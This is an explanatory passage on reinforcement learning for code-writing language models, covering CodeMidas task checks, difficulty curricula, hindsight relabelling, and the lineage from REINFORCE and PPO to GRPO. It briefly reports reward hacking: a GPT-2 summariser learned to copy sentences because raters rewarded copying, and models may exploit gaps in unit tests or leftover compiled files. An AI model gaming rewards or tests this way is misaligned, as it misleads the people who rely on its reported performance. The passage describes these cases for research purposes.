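A task can pass both checks and still be unfair. Tests written for one developer's fix often require details that the bug report never mentioned, such as the exact wording of an error message or the name of an internal function. The developer's fix passes by definition, but a model that fixes the bug differently gets no reward. Prime Intellect's checks cannot detect these cases, which it regards as pure noise in training.

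In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), from the phone maker Xiaomi and several universities, create tasks from a project's source code alone, without relying on its history or tests. An AI agent explores the project, chooses a feature that users can call from outside, and deletes the code behind it. The task is to write that code again. The agent describes what the feature should do, runs the original version on many inputs, and turns the results into hidden tests. It then loosens any test that requires something the description doesn't mention. For example, a test may check for a certain type of error but not the wording of its message.

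Each task then goes through several rounds of checking:

- In six fresh copies of the environment, the tests must fail twice without the feature and pass four times with the original code restored.
- An agent searches the environment for leftovers, such as compiled files, that would let a model recover the deleted code without doing the work.
- A coding agent attempts the task four times, and a reviewing agent looks for correct solutions that failed and incorrect ones that passed.
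- A strong model makes several more attempts, and the task survives only if some succeed and some fail.

The last check applies the idea behind dynamic sampling before training starts. It also catches some faulty tests, because a task that nobody can solve may be broken.

The result was 5,545 training tasks from 3,185 projects in 23 programming languages. These tasks are much larger than contest problems. The median original solution adds or removes 142 lines, while human solutions to APPS problems average 18 lines. Two thirds of the tasks involve at least two files.

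Ye and colleagues trained Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2.5 on these tasks with GRPO, rewarding only solutions that passed every test. The model improved on all five outside benchmarks. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of repairs to existing projects, its score rose from 10.0% to 21.7%. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, it rose from 63.7% to 72.2%. On ProgramBench, which requires a model to build entire programs, the share of programs that passed at least 95% of their tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%.

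The results from Ye and colleagues suggest that gains from reinforcement learning can spread at least across different kinds of programming when the training tasks are varied, whereas Nair, the former OpenAI researcher, found that gains don't spread far beyond the training tasks. The gains may have spread partly because the model learned to explore more before editing code. By late in training, it looked things up about 40 times before its first edit, up from 27 at the start, and it also explored more on three of the outside benchmarks. But Ye and colleagues did not train a comparison model on an equally large set of tasks from only a few projects, so how much variety contributed is still a guess.

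They did test the number of tasks and the effect of checking them:

| Training tasks | DeepSWE | Held-out CodeMidas tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 checked | 17.6% | 41.3% |
| 3,000 checked | 19.1% | 43.2% |
| 5,545 checked | 21.7% | 44.7% |
| About 8,000 unchecked | 17.1% | 40.2% |

Ye and colleagues conclude from the first three rows that more good tasks lead to better models, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. They compared the models over 70 training steps with a batch size of 32. If each step used 32 tasks, no run could have used more than 2,240. The run with 1,000 tasks must then have repeated many, which may have held it back. The other two runs would both have drawn random tasks that were mostly new to them. The larger pool could hardly have helped, so the 2.7-point difference between those two runs on DeepSWE may be due to chance.

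All the runs had the same training settings, so the model trained on unchecked tasks (last row) had as much practice as the others, yet it still did worse than the one trained on only 1,000 checked tasks. The held-out tasks had passed the same checks as the training tasks, which may have favoured the models trained on checked sets, but DeepSWE is an independent benchmark. On a third benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the model trained on the full checked set scored only 0.6 points higher than the one trained on unchecked tasks.

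Unchecked tasks can reward wrong programs and penalise correct ones, or they can waste attempts because every attempt gets the same result. Ye and colleagues removed all the checks together, so their experiment cannot separate these effects. The difference matters because dynamic sampling during training would recover much of the wasted effort but would not fix a test that rewards the wrong program.

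## Reaching a first success: curricula and relabelling from robotics

A model learns nothing from even a well-checked problem if every attempt fails, and dynamic sampling would discard such a problem. Robotics researchers had already faced this difficulty. In one task from 2017, a simulated robot arm had to lift a box to a point in the air, and its reward stayed the same until the box arrived. An untrained arm moves more or less at random, so it almost never grips the box, and gripping alone would not change the reward.

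To get a first success, researchers in robotics and games started with easier conditions, started the agent close to the goal, or treated a failure as a success at a different task. Others have since tried all three methods on language models.

### The Rubik's cube hand

Before OpenAI closed its robotics work, Zaremba's team built a robot hand that learned entirely in simulation. No simulation matches a real hand exactly, so the team varied the simulated friction, gravity, cube size and many other properties within set ranges, a technique called domain randomization. A network that works in many slightly inaccurate simulations is more likely to work on the real hand. The team had previously spent months tuning these ranges manually. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues automated this step in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019).

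Training starts in a single simulated world that uses values measured on the real robot. Each property $i$ has a range from $\phi_i^L$ to $\phi_i^H$, which at first has no width. From time to time, the system sets one property to the edge of its range, draws the others at random from theirs, and counts how many goals the hand reaches. Once it has enough results for that edge, it compares their average $\bar p$ with a high threshold $t_H$ and a low threshold $t_L$. An upper edge then moves as follows:

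$$\phi_i^H \leftarrow \begin{cases} \phi_i^H + \Delta & \text{if } \bar p \ge t_H \\ \phi_i^H - \Delta & \text{if } \bar p \le t_L \end{cases}$$

A lower edge moves in the opposite direction, so good performance always widens the range. By the end of training, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is about 9.8), and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres.

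An existing program computed the solution to the cube, and the network only had to carry out the moves. The test sequence required 43 steps, and each network had ten trials on the real hand. After two weeks of training, the hand completed an average of 1.8 steps with hand-tuned ranges and 3.8 with automatic ranges. The best network, which trained for months on more computers, averaged 26.8 steps. It got at least halfway in six trials and finished in two. Those trials used a cube with built-in sensors. With cameras alone, the same network got halfway twice and never finished.

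Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether widening the ranges gradually mattered, using the simpler task of turning a block in simulation. Networks trained with fixed ranges from the start learned more slowly than one whose ranges grew, and wider fixed ranges slowed learning further. The researchers suspected that with wide enough ranges, a new network would never get enough reward to learn at all. They did not observe this, and the hand was rewarded for every movement that brought the object closer to its target, so its reward was not sparse.

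### Adjusting difficulty for language models

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) applied a similar rule to language models. They wrote 400 small problem generators, each with an adjustable difficulty level and a program that checks the answers. In the sorting generator, for example, a higher level means a longer list. Training starts at level 0. When the model gets 90% of the answers right at the hardest level in use, the generator adds the next level. It eventually drops the easiest levels.

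In the sorting experiment, a model trained only on levels 0 and 1 soon mastered them and stopped learning. With levels 0 to 100, most problems were unsuitable and the model learned slowly. The adaptive version kept the highest share of problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. When Zeng and colleagues trained models on 256 generators together, the levels reached after 400 updates ranged from 0 to 12. A fixed range of 0 to 20 for every generator covered all of these levels but gave consistently worse results than the adaptive version.

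They then took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on a collection of 136,000 problems. Training on all 400 generators raised its average score on six benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training raised it by only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much compute. The generators also supplied new kinds of problems, so this comparison doesn't show how much the adaptive difficulty contributed.

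The models in these experiments, though, worked out each answer directly instead of writing a program, so longer lists were harder to sort. A program that sorts ten numbers can usually sort a thousand, so lengthening the list would barely make the task harder for a model that writes code. Most programming problems have no setting that gradually increases their difficulty, so researchers have to order existing problems by difficulty instead.

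Human difficulty labels are a poor guide to that order. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the labels in APPS+, a cleaned version of APPS, often didn't match how hard the problems were for a 3-billion-parameter model. *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (2026) instead tracked difficulty as it changed during training on 511 LiveCodeBench problems. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured difficulty, compared with 0.77 for the best earlier method. That experiment tested only the estimates, because most curriculum methods were developed for mathematics and might have needed changes for a fair comparison on code. *TAROT* (2026) ordered the tests within each problem by difficulty and found that the best order depends on how capable the model already is.

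Even a perfect difficulty estimate may not be enough to reach a first success. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built programming tasks from Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tape. They invented a small programming language for the solutions, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. In one family of tasks, the factory had to accept tapes that contained a given colour pattern. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of these tasks in 128 attempts at each, and training it using GRPO with a pass/fail reward made no progress.

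Sun and colleagues then trained the model on basic tasks, followed by one of two families of intermediate tasks of similar difficulty. After training on the family that involved matching more general colour patterns, the model learned to solve nearly all the target tasks. After the other family, which treated the colours as binary digits and compared numbers, its score stayed low, so the easier problems had to share an idea with the hard ones to help.

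Partial credit also worked on the target family, but only as a first stage. When the reward was the fraction of tests passed, progress levelled off after about 100 updates with almost no complete solutions. Sun and colleagues then switched to the pass/fail reward. The share of attempts that passed every test stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The 2026 comparison of the two rewards left open whether partial credit can help a model get started. This result shows that it can, at least on some tasks, but on a harder Manufactoria family it never led to a complete solution.

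Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, had less success with partial credit. On a graph-search task that their model never solved, methods with denser rewards, incentives for variety or better credit assignment all failed. Adding easier versions of the task to the training set worked without any change to the learning algorithm.

### Learning a game backwards

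Another way to make a task easier is to start the agent near its end. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb down a ladder, cross a rope, climb down another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder before reaching the first key. An agent that acts at random gets a reward about once in half a million steps.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, recorded one good game using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. They placed the agent near the end of this recording and trained it with PPO to score at least as many points from there as the demonstrator had. Once 20% of its attempts did so, they moved the starting point a little earlier, repeating this until the agent played from the beginning. The agent's reward was always the game score, and it was never trained to copy the recorded moves.

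A toy problem shows why this helps. Suppose an agent has to choose correctly between two actions $N$ times in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start. Random play needs on the order of $2^N$ steps to reach the reward, which is about a million for $N = 20$. An agent that starts one step from the end finds the reward almost at once. If its starting point then moves back one step at a time, it has only one new choice to learn at each stage, and the total number of steps grows roughly as $N^2$, or 400 for $N = 20$, ignoring constant factors.

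The trained agent scored 74,500 points, higher than the demonstration's 71,500 and any previously published result. It had learned to pick up extra diamonds and to use a key that, unknown to Salimans and Chen, reappears after a while. But the agent was fragile, and its average score fell to 8,400 when they made it act at random 1% of the time. They also failed to find settings that worked for the full games of *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*.

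### StepCoder

Starting partway through a program is easier than starting partway through a game, because the first part of a correct program can go in the prompt. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *StepCoder*, using reference solutions from APPS+, a dataset they built by removing or repairing faulty APPS problems. At first the model writes only the end of the program. Each time its success rate on a problem passes a threshold, StepCoder removes more of the reference solution, until the model has only the problem statement.

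The starting points are at conditional statements such as `if`, because each one adds a path the program can take. A solution with $E$ conditional statements gets about $\sqrt{E}$ stages, so one with nine gets three. The rewards follow CodeRL's scale, the update rule is PPO, and the supplied code doesn't contribute to the update.

StepCoder's other component excludes unexecuted code from the training update. In one APPS solution, only 75% of the program runs on a test input. If such a program passes, ordinary PPO also reinforces the other 25%, whatever it contains. Unlike RLTF's penalty on the faulty line, this exclusion also works for programs that don't crash.

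Dou and colleagues started from DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and measured pass@1 on held-out APPS+ problems:

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.4% | 18.7% | 3.6% | 29.2% |
| Imitation of APPS+ solutions | 50.1% | 19.0% | 6.4% | 29.8% |
| PPO | 53.7% | 20.1% | 5.0% | 31.7% |
| PPO with masking | 58.7% | 21.7% | 7.1% | 34.6% |
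| PPO with the backward curriculum | 58.4% | 23.3% | 8.6% | 35.5% |
| PPO with both | 59.7% | 23.5% | 8.6% | 36.1% |

The curriculum added 3.8 points to plain PPO and masking added 2.9, but together they added only 4.4, so much of their benefit overlapped. Dou and colleagues emphasise that the curriculum helped on competition problems, where the score rose from 5.0% to 8.6%. Judging by the percentages, the test set has about 140 such problems, so the rise is about five problems. Most of the additional solutions were to easier problems. On HumanEval, StepCoder scored 78.7%, one problem better than the starting model's 78.0%. On MBPP, the score rose from 64.2% to 67.0%.

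A backward curriculum suits programs less well than games in one respect. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, each earlier starting point adds a similar obstacle. In a contest program, the hardest decision is often which algorithm to use, and the first few lines may already reveal it. A model can get good at finishing such programs without learning to choose the algorithm, because it has to make that choice unaided only in the last stage. StepCoder also needs a reference solution for every problem, and the model has to continue in that solution's style even if it would have taken another approach.

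Later experiments suggest that practice with partial solutions can still carry over to whole problems, although most of the evidence comes from mathematics. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) trained a model on hard problems with part of a solution supplied, and it also improved on the same problems without that help. Its pass@32 kept rising while that of ordinary reinforcement learning levelled off, so it was learning to solve additional problems. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts the length of the supplied part throughout training, because GRPO learns most when about half the attempts succeed. For agents that act over many steps, *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) starts training near the end of a successful run and works back to the original task.

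### Turning a failure into a success

Hindsight experience replay turns failed attempts into successes at other goals. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) give the example of a hockey player who misses the net to the right. A standard algorithm learns only that the shot failed, but the player could also learn how to hit the spot where the puck went, since the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

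Relabelling requires the network to receive the goal as part of its input. After each attempt, the system stores what happened twice, once with the original goal and once with the goal changed to whatever the attempt achieved, so the second copy is always a success. As the network learns to reach more of the goals it is given, it eventually reaches the ones the researchers asked for.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested relabelling on a string of $n$ bits, where the agent flips one bit at a time to match a target string. Ordinary Q-learning, which learns to predict the reward each action will lead to, solved the task for up to 13 bits, and for up to 50 with relabelling. They then trained the simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box. Their learning algorithm solved none of these tasks without relabelling, but learned all three almost perfectly with it. On a real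 robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after they retrained it with small errors added to its measurements.

At first, the arm needed extra help to learn to lift the box. The researchers recorded one state in which the arm already held the box and started half the attempts there, much as in a backward curriculum. They later found that this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table. They also tried rewarding the arm for moving the box closer to its target, but this failed on every task. In some experiments, the arm learned not to touch the box because a clumsy push could reduce its reward.

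The same idea works for programs. Suppose the task is to find a function that turns [3, 9, 4] into 9 and [7, 2, 5] into 7, and the model writes this:

```python
def f(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[0]
```

The program returns 3 and 2, so it fails. But it does solve a different task, turning [3, 9, 4] into 3 and [7, 2, 5] into 2. A model that trains on this relabelled example learns something about sorting and picking out an element, and to solve the original task it only has to replace `ordered[0]` with `ordered[-1]`.

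### CodeIt

*CodeIt* (Butt, Manczak and colleagues, 2024) used this method on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles about coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their outputs, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. CodeIt writes a program for the rule in a small language designed for such puzzles.

The model was a version of CodeT5 with 220 million parameters. It first learned from 400 puzzles with known solutions and from thousands of random variations on those solutions. In each of 100 rounds, it then wrote up to 24 programs for each of 400 new puzzles. CodeIt ran them, discarded those that were invalid or too slow, and stored the rest with the outputs they really produced. If $I$ stands for the input grids and $\rho$ for the program, the model then trained on the loss

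$$L = -\log p_\theta\big(\rho \mid I, \rho(I)\big)$$

This is ordinary imitation, which is safe here because every stored program is correct for its new task. CodeIt also sampled programs more often if they had produced more of the original puzzle's required outputs.

It solved 59 of the 400 puzzles with up to three answers per puzzle, more than any earlier published method tested on the full set. The table shows the results when Butt and colleagues removed one part at a time. The first column of results counts only the programs the model wrote in the final round, and the second counts every program found along the way.

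| Version | Final model | All programs found |
|---|---|---|
| Complete CodeIt | 49 | 59 |
| No relabelling | 24 | 42 |
| No preference for useful programs | 38 | 58 |
| No random variations | 17 | 20 |
| No pretraining | 9 | 35 |

Relabelling doubled the number of puzzles the final model could solve. Without it, CodeIt found solutions to 42 puzzles, as many as Butt and colleagues found by randomly altering the original 400 programs without a language model.

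ARC suits this method because its tasks consist of inputs and outputs, so running a program is enough to create a new task. Most programming problems also have an English description. If a program meant to find the largest number finds the smallest, the description has to be rewritten as well as the expected outputs. A language model can do this, but it may describe the program wrongly. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) relabelled the runs of language-model agents with new tasks and reported higher success rates on all its benchmarks. It used the runs to write a knowledge base for the agent instead of training the model on them.

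The relabelled tasks may also be useless. A person might want a box at any spot on a table, but few people want a program that sorts a list, deletes every third element and returns the length of what remains. Relabelling would even count a program that always prints 7 as a correct solution to the task of printing 7. CodeIt favoured programs that partly solve real puzzles, which was meant to limit this problem. Without this prioritisation, the final model solved 38 puzzles instead of 49. Programs that crash produce no output to relabel. In a separate test, CodeIt failed on every puzzle whose known solution was longer than 11 lines, so relabelling did not enable it to progress from short programs to long ones.

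### Pretraining as a head start

CodeIt's final model did far worse without either pretraining or the random variations that had made up most of its warm start. Larger pretrained models need less help. According to *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 solved 20.75% of ARC tasks with one program per task, compared with 14.75% for CodeIt after 100 rounds of training.

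StepCoder also started from a strong model, DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, which already solved about half of the introductory problems. Plain PPO therefore had successes to learn from even before Dou and colleagues added a curriculum. The agent in *Montezuma's Revenge*, by contrast, started with no knowledge of ladders or keys, and the robot hand needed about 13,000 years of simulated experience. Pretraining on public code gives a language model much of what those networks had to discover, and a warm start on correct programs resembles learning from thousands of demonstrations.

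Sun and colleagues also asked their Qwen model to write ordinary programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model could already solve some of the basic versions, so they used a pass/fail reward from the start. After about 200 updates, it passed roughly 70% of its training tasks. In the same study, they needed partial credit or a chain of easier tasks only for the invented Manufactoria language, in which the model had no successes after pretraining.

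## The update rule: from simulated robots to language models

Once a model solves some of its problems, the training system has to use those successes to change the model's parameters. PPOCoder and StepCoder did this with PPO, and CodeMidas with GRPO. Both rules grew out of methods that John Schulman and his colleagues developed between 2015 and 2017, mainly on simulated robots. Each method fixed a weakness in an earlier one. These weaknesses all affect a robot controller that starts untrained, but they may not all affect a pretrained language model, so researchers have since tried removing the fixes.

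### The noise in REINFORCE

REINFORCE gives the right update on average, but the update from a single batch can be far off. Part of the noise comes from using raw rewards. Take again the program that is complete except for the last digit of `i % 2 == ?`, where the model picks the correct 0 with probability 0.3. The true slope is 0.21, and every draw gives one estimate of it. Subtracting a baseline of 0.3, the average reward, doesn't change the mean of these estimates but brings them much closer together:

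| Draw | Probability | Estimate without a baseline | Estimate with a baseline of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct digit | 0.3 | 1 × 0.7 = 0.70 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |
| Wrong digit | 0.7 | 0 | (−0.3) × (−0.3) = 0.09 |
| Mean | | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Variance | | 0.103 | 0.034 |

With the baseline, a third as many draws give the same precision.

A single baseline for the whole attempt still doesn't show which tokens mattered. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) that the noise also grows with the length of the attempt, because each action's effect is mixed up with those of the actions before and after it.

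### Generalized advantage estimation

Their remedy uses a critic to predict the final reward of an unfinished attempt. Write $V(s_t)$ for the prediction before action $t$ and $r_t$ for any reward that arrives immediately after it. The change in outlook that the action brings is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and the estimated advantage of the action is a weighted sum of this change and all later ones:

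$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The setting $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. (The full formula also discounts later rewards, but work on language models usually leaves this out.)

Suppose a model writes a three-line program. The critic predicts a reward of 0.3 at the start, 0.6 after the first line and 0.5 after the second, and the finished program passes its tests and earns 1. The three changes are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.5, which give these advantages:

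| $\lambda$ | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.50 |
| 0.5 | +0.375 | +0.15 | +0.50 |
| 1 | +0.70 | +0.40 | +0.50 |

With $\lambda = 1$, each line's advantage is the real result minus the critic's prediction before that line. This is correct on average even if the critic is poor, but it is noisy because it includes the luck of all later lines. With $\lambda = 0$, the advantages of the first two lines depend entirely on the critic. If the critic is right, the second line made success less likely and the update correctly discourages it, but if the critic is wrong, the update is biased. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem, because more samples reduce noise, while a biased method can settle on a bad policy even with unlimited samples.

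The method was tested on simulated robots, including a two-legged one with 10 motors. This robot learned a fast, stable run after the equivalent of 5.8 days of practice, and did best with $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gave poor results. When the robot had to stand up from lying on its back, having a critic always helped, but $\lambda = 0.96$ and $\lambda = 1$ worked about equally well.

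### Trust regions

A better estimate of the direction doesn't determine how far to move. In supervised learning, a step that is too large does limited harm because it doesn't affect the next batch of data. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own data, so if a bad step leaves a robot only able to fall over, its next attempts will contain little to learn from.

Trust region policy optimization, or TRPO, which came out a few months before the work on advantage estimation, limits how much the policy's behaviour may change in one update. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, maximise

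$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\,\hat A_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{average } \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}}, p_\theta) \le \delta$$

Here $a_t$ is the action, $s_t$ is the situation, and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the data. The ratio corrects for how much more or less often the new policy would choose each action. The KL divergence, the basis of CompCoder's penalty, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Schulman and colleagues set the limit $\delta$ to 0.01 in their robot experiments. With two equally likely actions, that limit lets the probability of one rise from 50% to about 57%.

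They also proved that a related method, which subtracts a KL penalty instead of setting a limit, never makes the policy worse. But the penalty required by the theory is too large to be practical. If rewards are discounted by 1% per step, the penalty's weight is about 40,000 times the largest possible advantage, so each update would barely change the policy. The practical method uses the limit instead and gives up the strict guarantee.

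TRPO learned to control a simulated swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. An older method that differed mainly in using a fixed penalty never got the hopper or the walker to move forward. TRPO beat earlier methods on only some of the seven Atari games it was tested on, but it wasn't designed for games.

### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO solves a complicated constrained optimisation problem at every update and doesn't work with some common network designs. PPO gets a similar effect by changing the objective, which takes only a few lines of code. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) also wanted to take several gradient steps on each batch, to reduce the amount of data they had to collect. With an ordinary policy gradient, repeated steps on the same batch often change the policy so much that its performance collapses.

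If $\rho_t$ stands for the ratio $p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / p_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, the PPO objective is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

The first term inside the minimum is TRPO's objective. In the second, the clip function replaces any ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ with $1+\varepsilon$ and any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ with $1-\varepsilon$. Taking the smaller of the two terms means that the objective never gives extra credit for moving beyond these limits. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the cases work out as follows:

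| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | goes on rising |
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | no further push |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | push back up |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | no further push |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | push back down |

The third and fifth rows show why the minimum is needed. In both, the policy has moved the wrong way, perhaps because of an update meant for another action, and clipping alone would remove the gradient that corrects this. Clipping stops an action's own updates from pushing its probability further, but updates for other actions can still move the ratio past 1.2.

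Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result 1. Clipping with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ scored 0.82, the best self-adjusting KL penalty 0.74, and the best fixed penalty 0.72. With no limit on the update, the score was −0.39, largely because one robot ended up much worse than random. Other values of $\varepsilon$ gave 0.76 and 0.70, so changing $\varepsilon$ affected the score about as much as switching from the best clipping setting to the best penalty. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for limiting the update than for clipping in particular. On 49 Atari games, PPO learned fastest on 30, but ACER, an older and more complicated method, had the best final score on 28, compared with 19 for PPO.

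### Adapting PPO to language models

Two years later, OpenAI researchers applied PPO to GPT-2. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted text that people would like, such as a story continued in a cheerful tone. They asked people to choose the best of four continuations and trained a reward model, a network that predicts those choices. PPO then trained GPT-2 on the reward

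$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the continuation, $r$ is the reward model's score and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning. The second term lowers the reward when the model writes something that the original model would have found unlikely. On average, it equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two models.

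This penalty always compares the model with its starting version, whereas PPO's clipping compares it with the version from moments earlier. Clipping limits each update, but many small updates can still take the model far from where it started. Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty: it preserves variety, keeps the output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to score, and keeps the continuation coherent and on topic, which the people judging tone were not asked to check.

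The weight $\beta$ was hard to choose because runs with the same value sometimes drifted by quite different amounts. Some experiments therefore used a target for the drift and adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% at a time to keep the model near it. After training on 5,000 human choices, the model wrote descriptive continuations that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. For summaries, training on 60,000 choices mostly taught the model to copy whole sentences from the article, perhaps because the people comparing summaries used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

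OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, made this approach standard. The penalty now applied to every token, while the reward model's score still came only at the end of the response.

Some of these reasons are weaker for code. Unit tests remain valid even when a program looks unlike anything the original model would write, although a model that drifts far may find gaps in the tests. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that many adaptations for training reasoning models turn off the KL penalty entirely.

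### What a pretrained model still needs

PPO needs a lot of memory for large models. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues at the company Cohere (2024) point out that it typically keeps four models in memory: the one being trained, the starting model, the critic and the reward model. (With unit tests, the reward model is unnecessary.) The researchers suspected that much of this machinery solved problems that pretrained models don't have. An untrained robot controller might take almost any action, so its gradients vary widely. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, but after pretraining it puts nearly all the probability on a few.

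They tested this on two human-preference tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, with models of about 7 billion parameters. The reward was highest with $\lambda = 1$ and fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ to rely more on the critic's predictions. On the simulated robots, values slightly below 1 had usually worked best. Removing PPO's clipping made no meaningful difference. The model changed so slowly that clipping had affected less than 5% of each batch.

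Ahmadian and colleagues also questioned whether each token should count as a separate action. The reward depends only on the finished response, and the model's next input is always the text so far plus the token it just chose, so one can treat the entire response as a single action. Schulman similarly told TalkRL that answering questions was really a "contextual bandit problem", a task with one decision and one reward, in which each action is a full answer.

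This leaves plain REINFORCE, which needs only a good baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, draws $k$ responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

$$\hat A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

The table shows how often GPT-4, standing in for human judges, preferred each trained model's response to the reference text:

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Assistant (Pythia) | Assistant (Llama) |
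|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| PPO with no clipping and $\lambda = 1$ | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with the average of past rewards as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO with four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The largest gap, in the last column, probably makes PPO look worse than it is. The PPO-trained model's responses there averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that this PPO run had a problem that better tuning might have fixed. The RLOO version also generated four responses for every prompt. Still, the simpler methods outperformed PPO on all three tasks without a critic.

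A reward model gives almost every response a different score, while unit tests give most attempts the same score. These responses were also short, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it finishes a program. PPO's extra parts may therefore still be useful for code, even though they are unnecessary for a 60-token reply.

### How well critics judge partial answers

Mathematics problems are closer to code, since the solution has many steps and the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) checked what PPO's critic had learned on such problems. They stopped a 7-billion-parameter model partway through its solutions, had it finish each one 256 times, and took the share of correct answers as the true value of that partial solution. They then compared these values with the critic's predictions.

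The critic often rated hopeless partial solutions as promising, and vice versa. By the end of training, about 65% of its predictions were within 0.05 of the true value. For most of training, it did hardly better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic had memorised typical openings and could not judge the more varied steps that followed.

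This critic's predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variation in rewards, so by the usual measure it looked well trained. A critic can probably score well on that measure by learning which problems are hard. But to assign credit within a solution, it must also distinguish good steps from bad ones on the same problem, which this critic failed to do.

VinePPO keeps PPO but replaces the critic with sampling. At each step of a solution, the model writes nine fresh continuations, and the share that reach the right answer serves as $V(s_t)$. The idea comes from the "vine" version of TRPO, which started several short runs from the same point. That version had to return to earlier states, which limited it to simulators in robotics. A language model can restart from any point because its state is just the text so far.

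The extra sampling made each training round up to twice as slow for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as slow for the 1.1-billion-parameter model. Even so, VinePPO's total time to reach PPO's best accuracy was shorter by a factor of about 1.5 for the larger model and 3 for the smaller one. It also beat RLOO and GRPO, which assign the same credit to every token in an answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned the settings for PPO and changed only the value estimates for VinePPO, so the gain over PPO must come from better credit assignment. On much longer answers, sampling nine continuations from every step would take far more compute, and for code the system would have to run the tests on each one.

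### GRPO

The Chinese company DeepSeek took the cheaper route and dropped step-by-step credit. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, and gave two reasons for removing the critic. It is usually about as large as the model itself, and it is hard to train a critic to be accurate at every token when only the last one receives a reward. (By Kazemnejad and colleagues' count, a critic for a 7-billion-parameter model adds 112 gigabytes of memory during training.)

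GRPO samples a group of $G$ attempts $W_1, \dots, W_G$ at the same problem and computes each attempt's advantage from the rewards in the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

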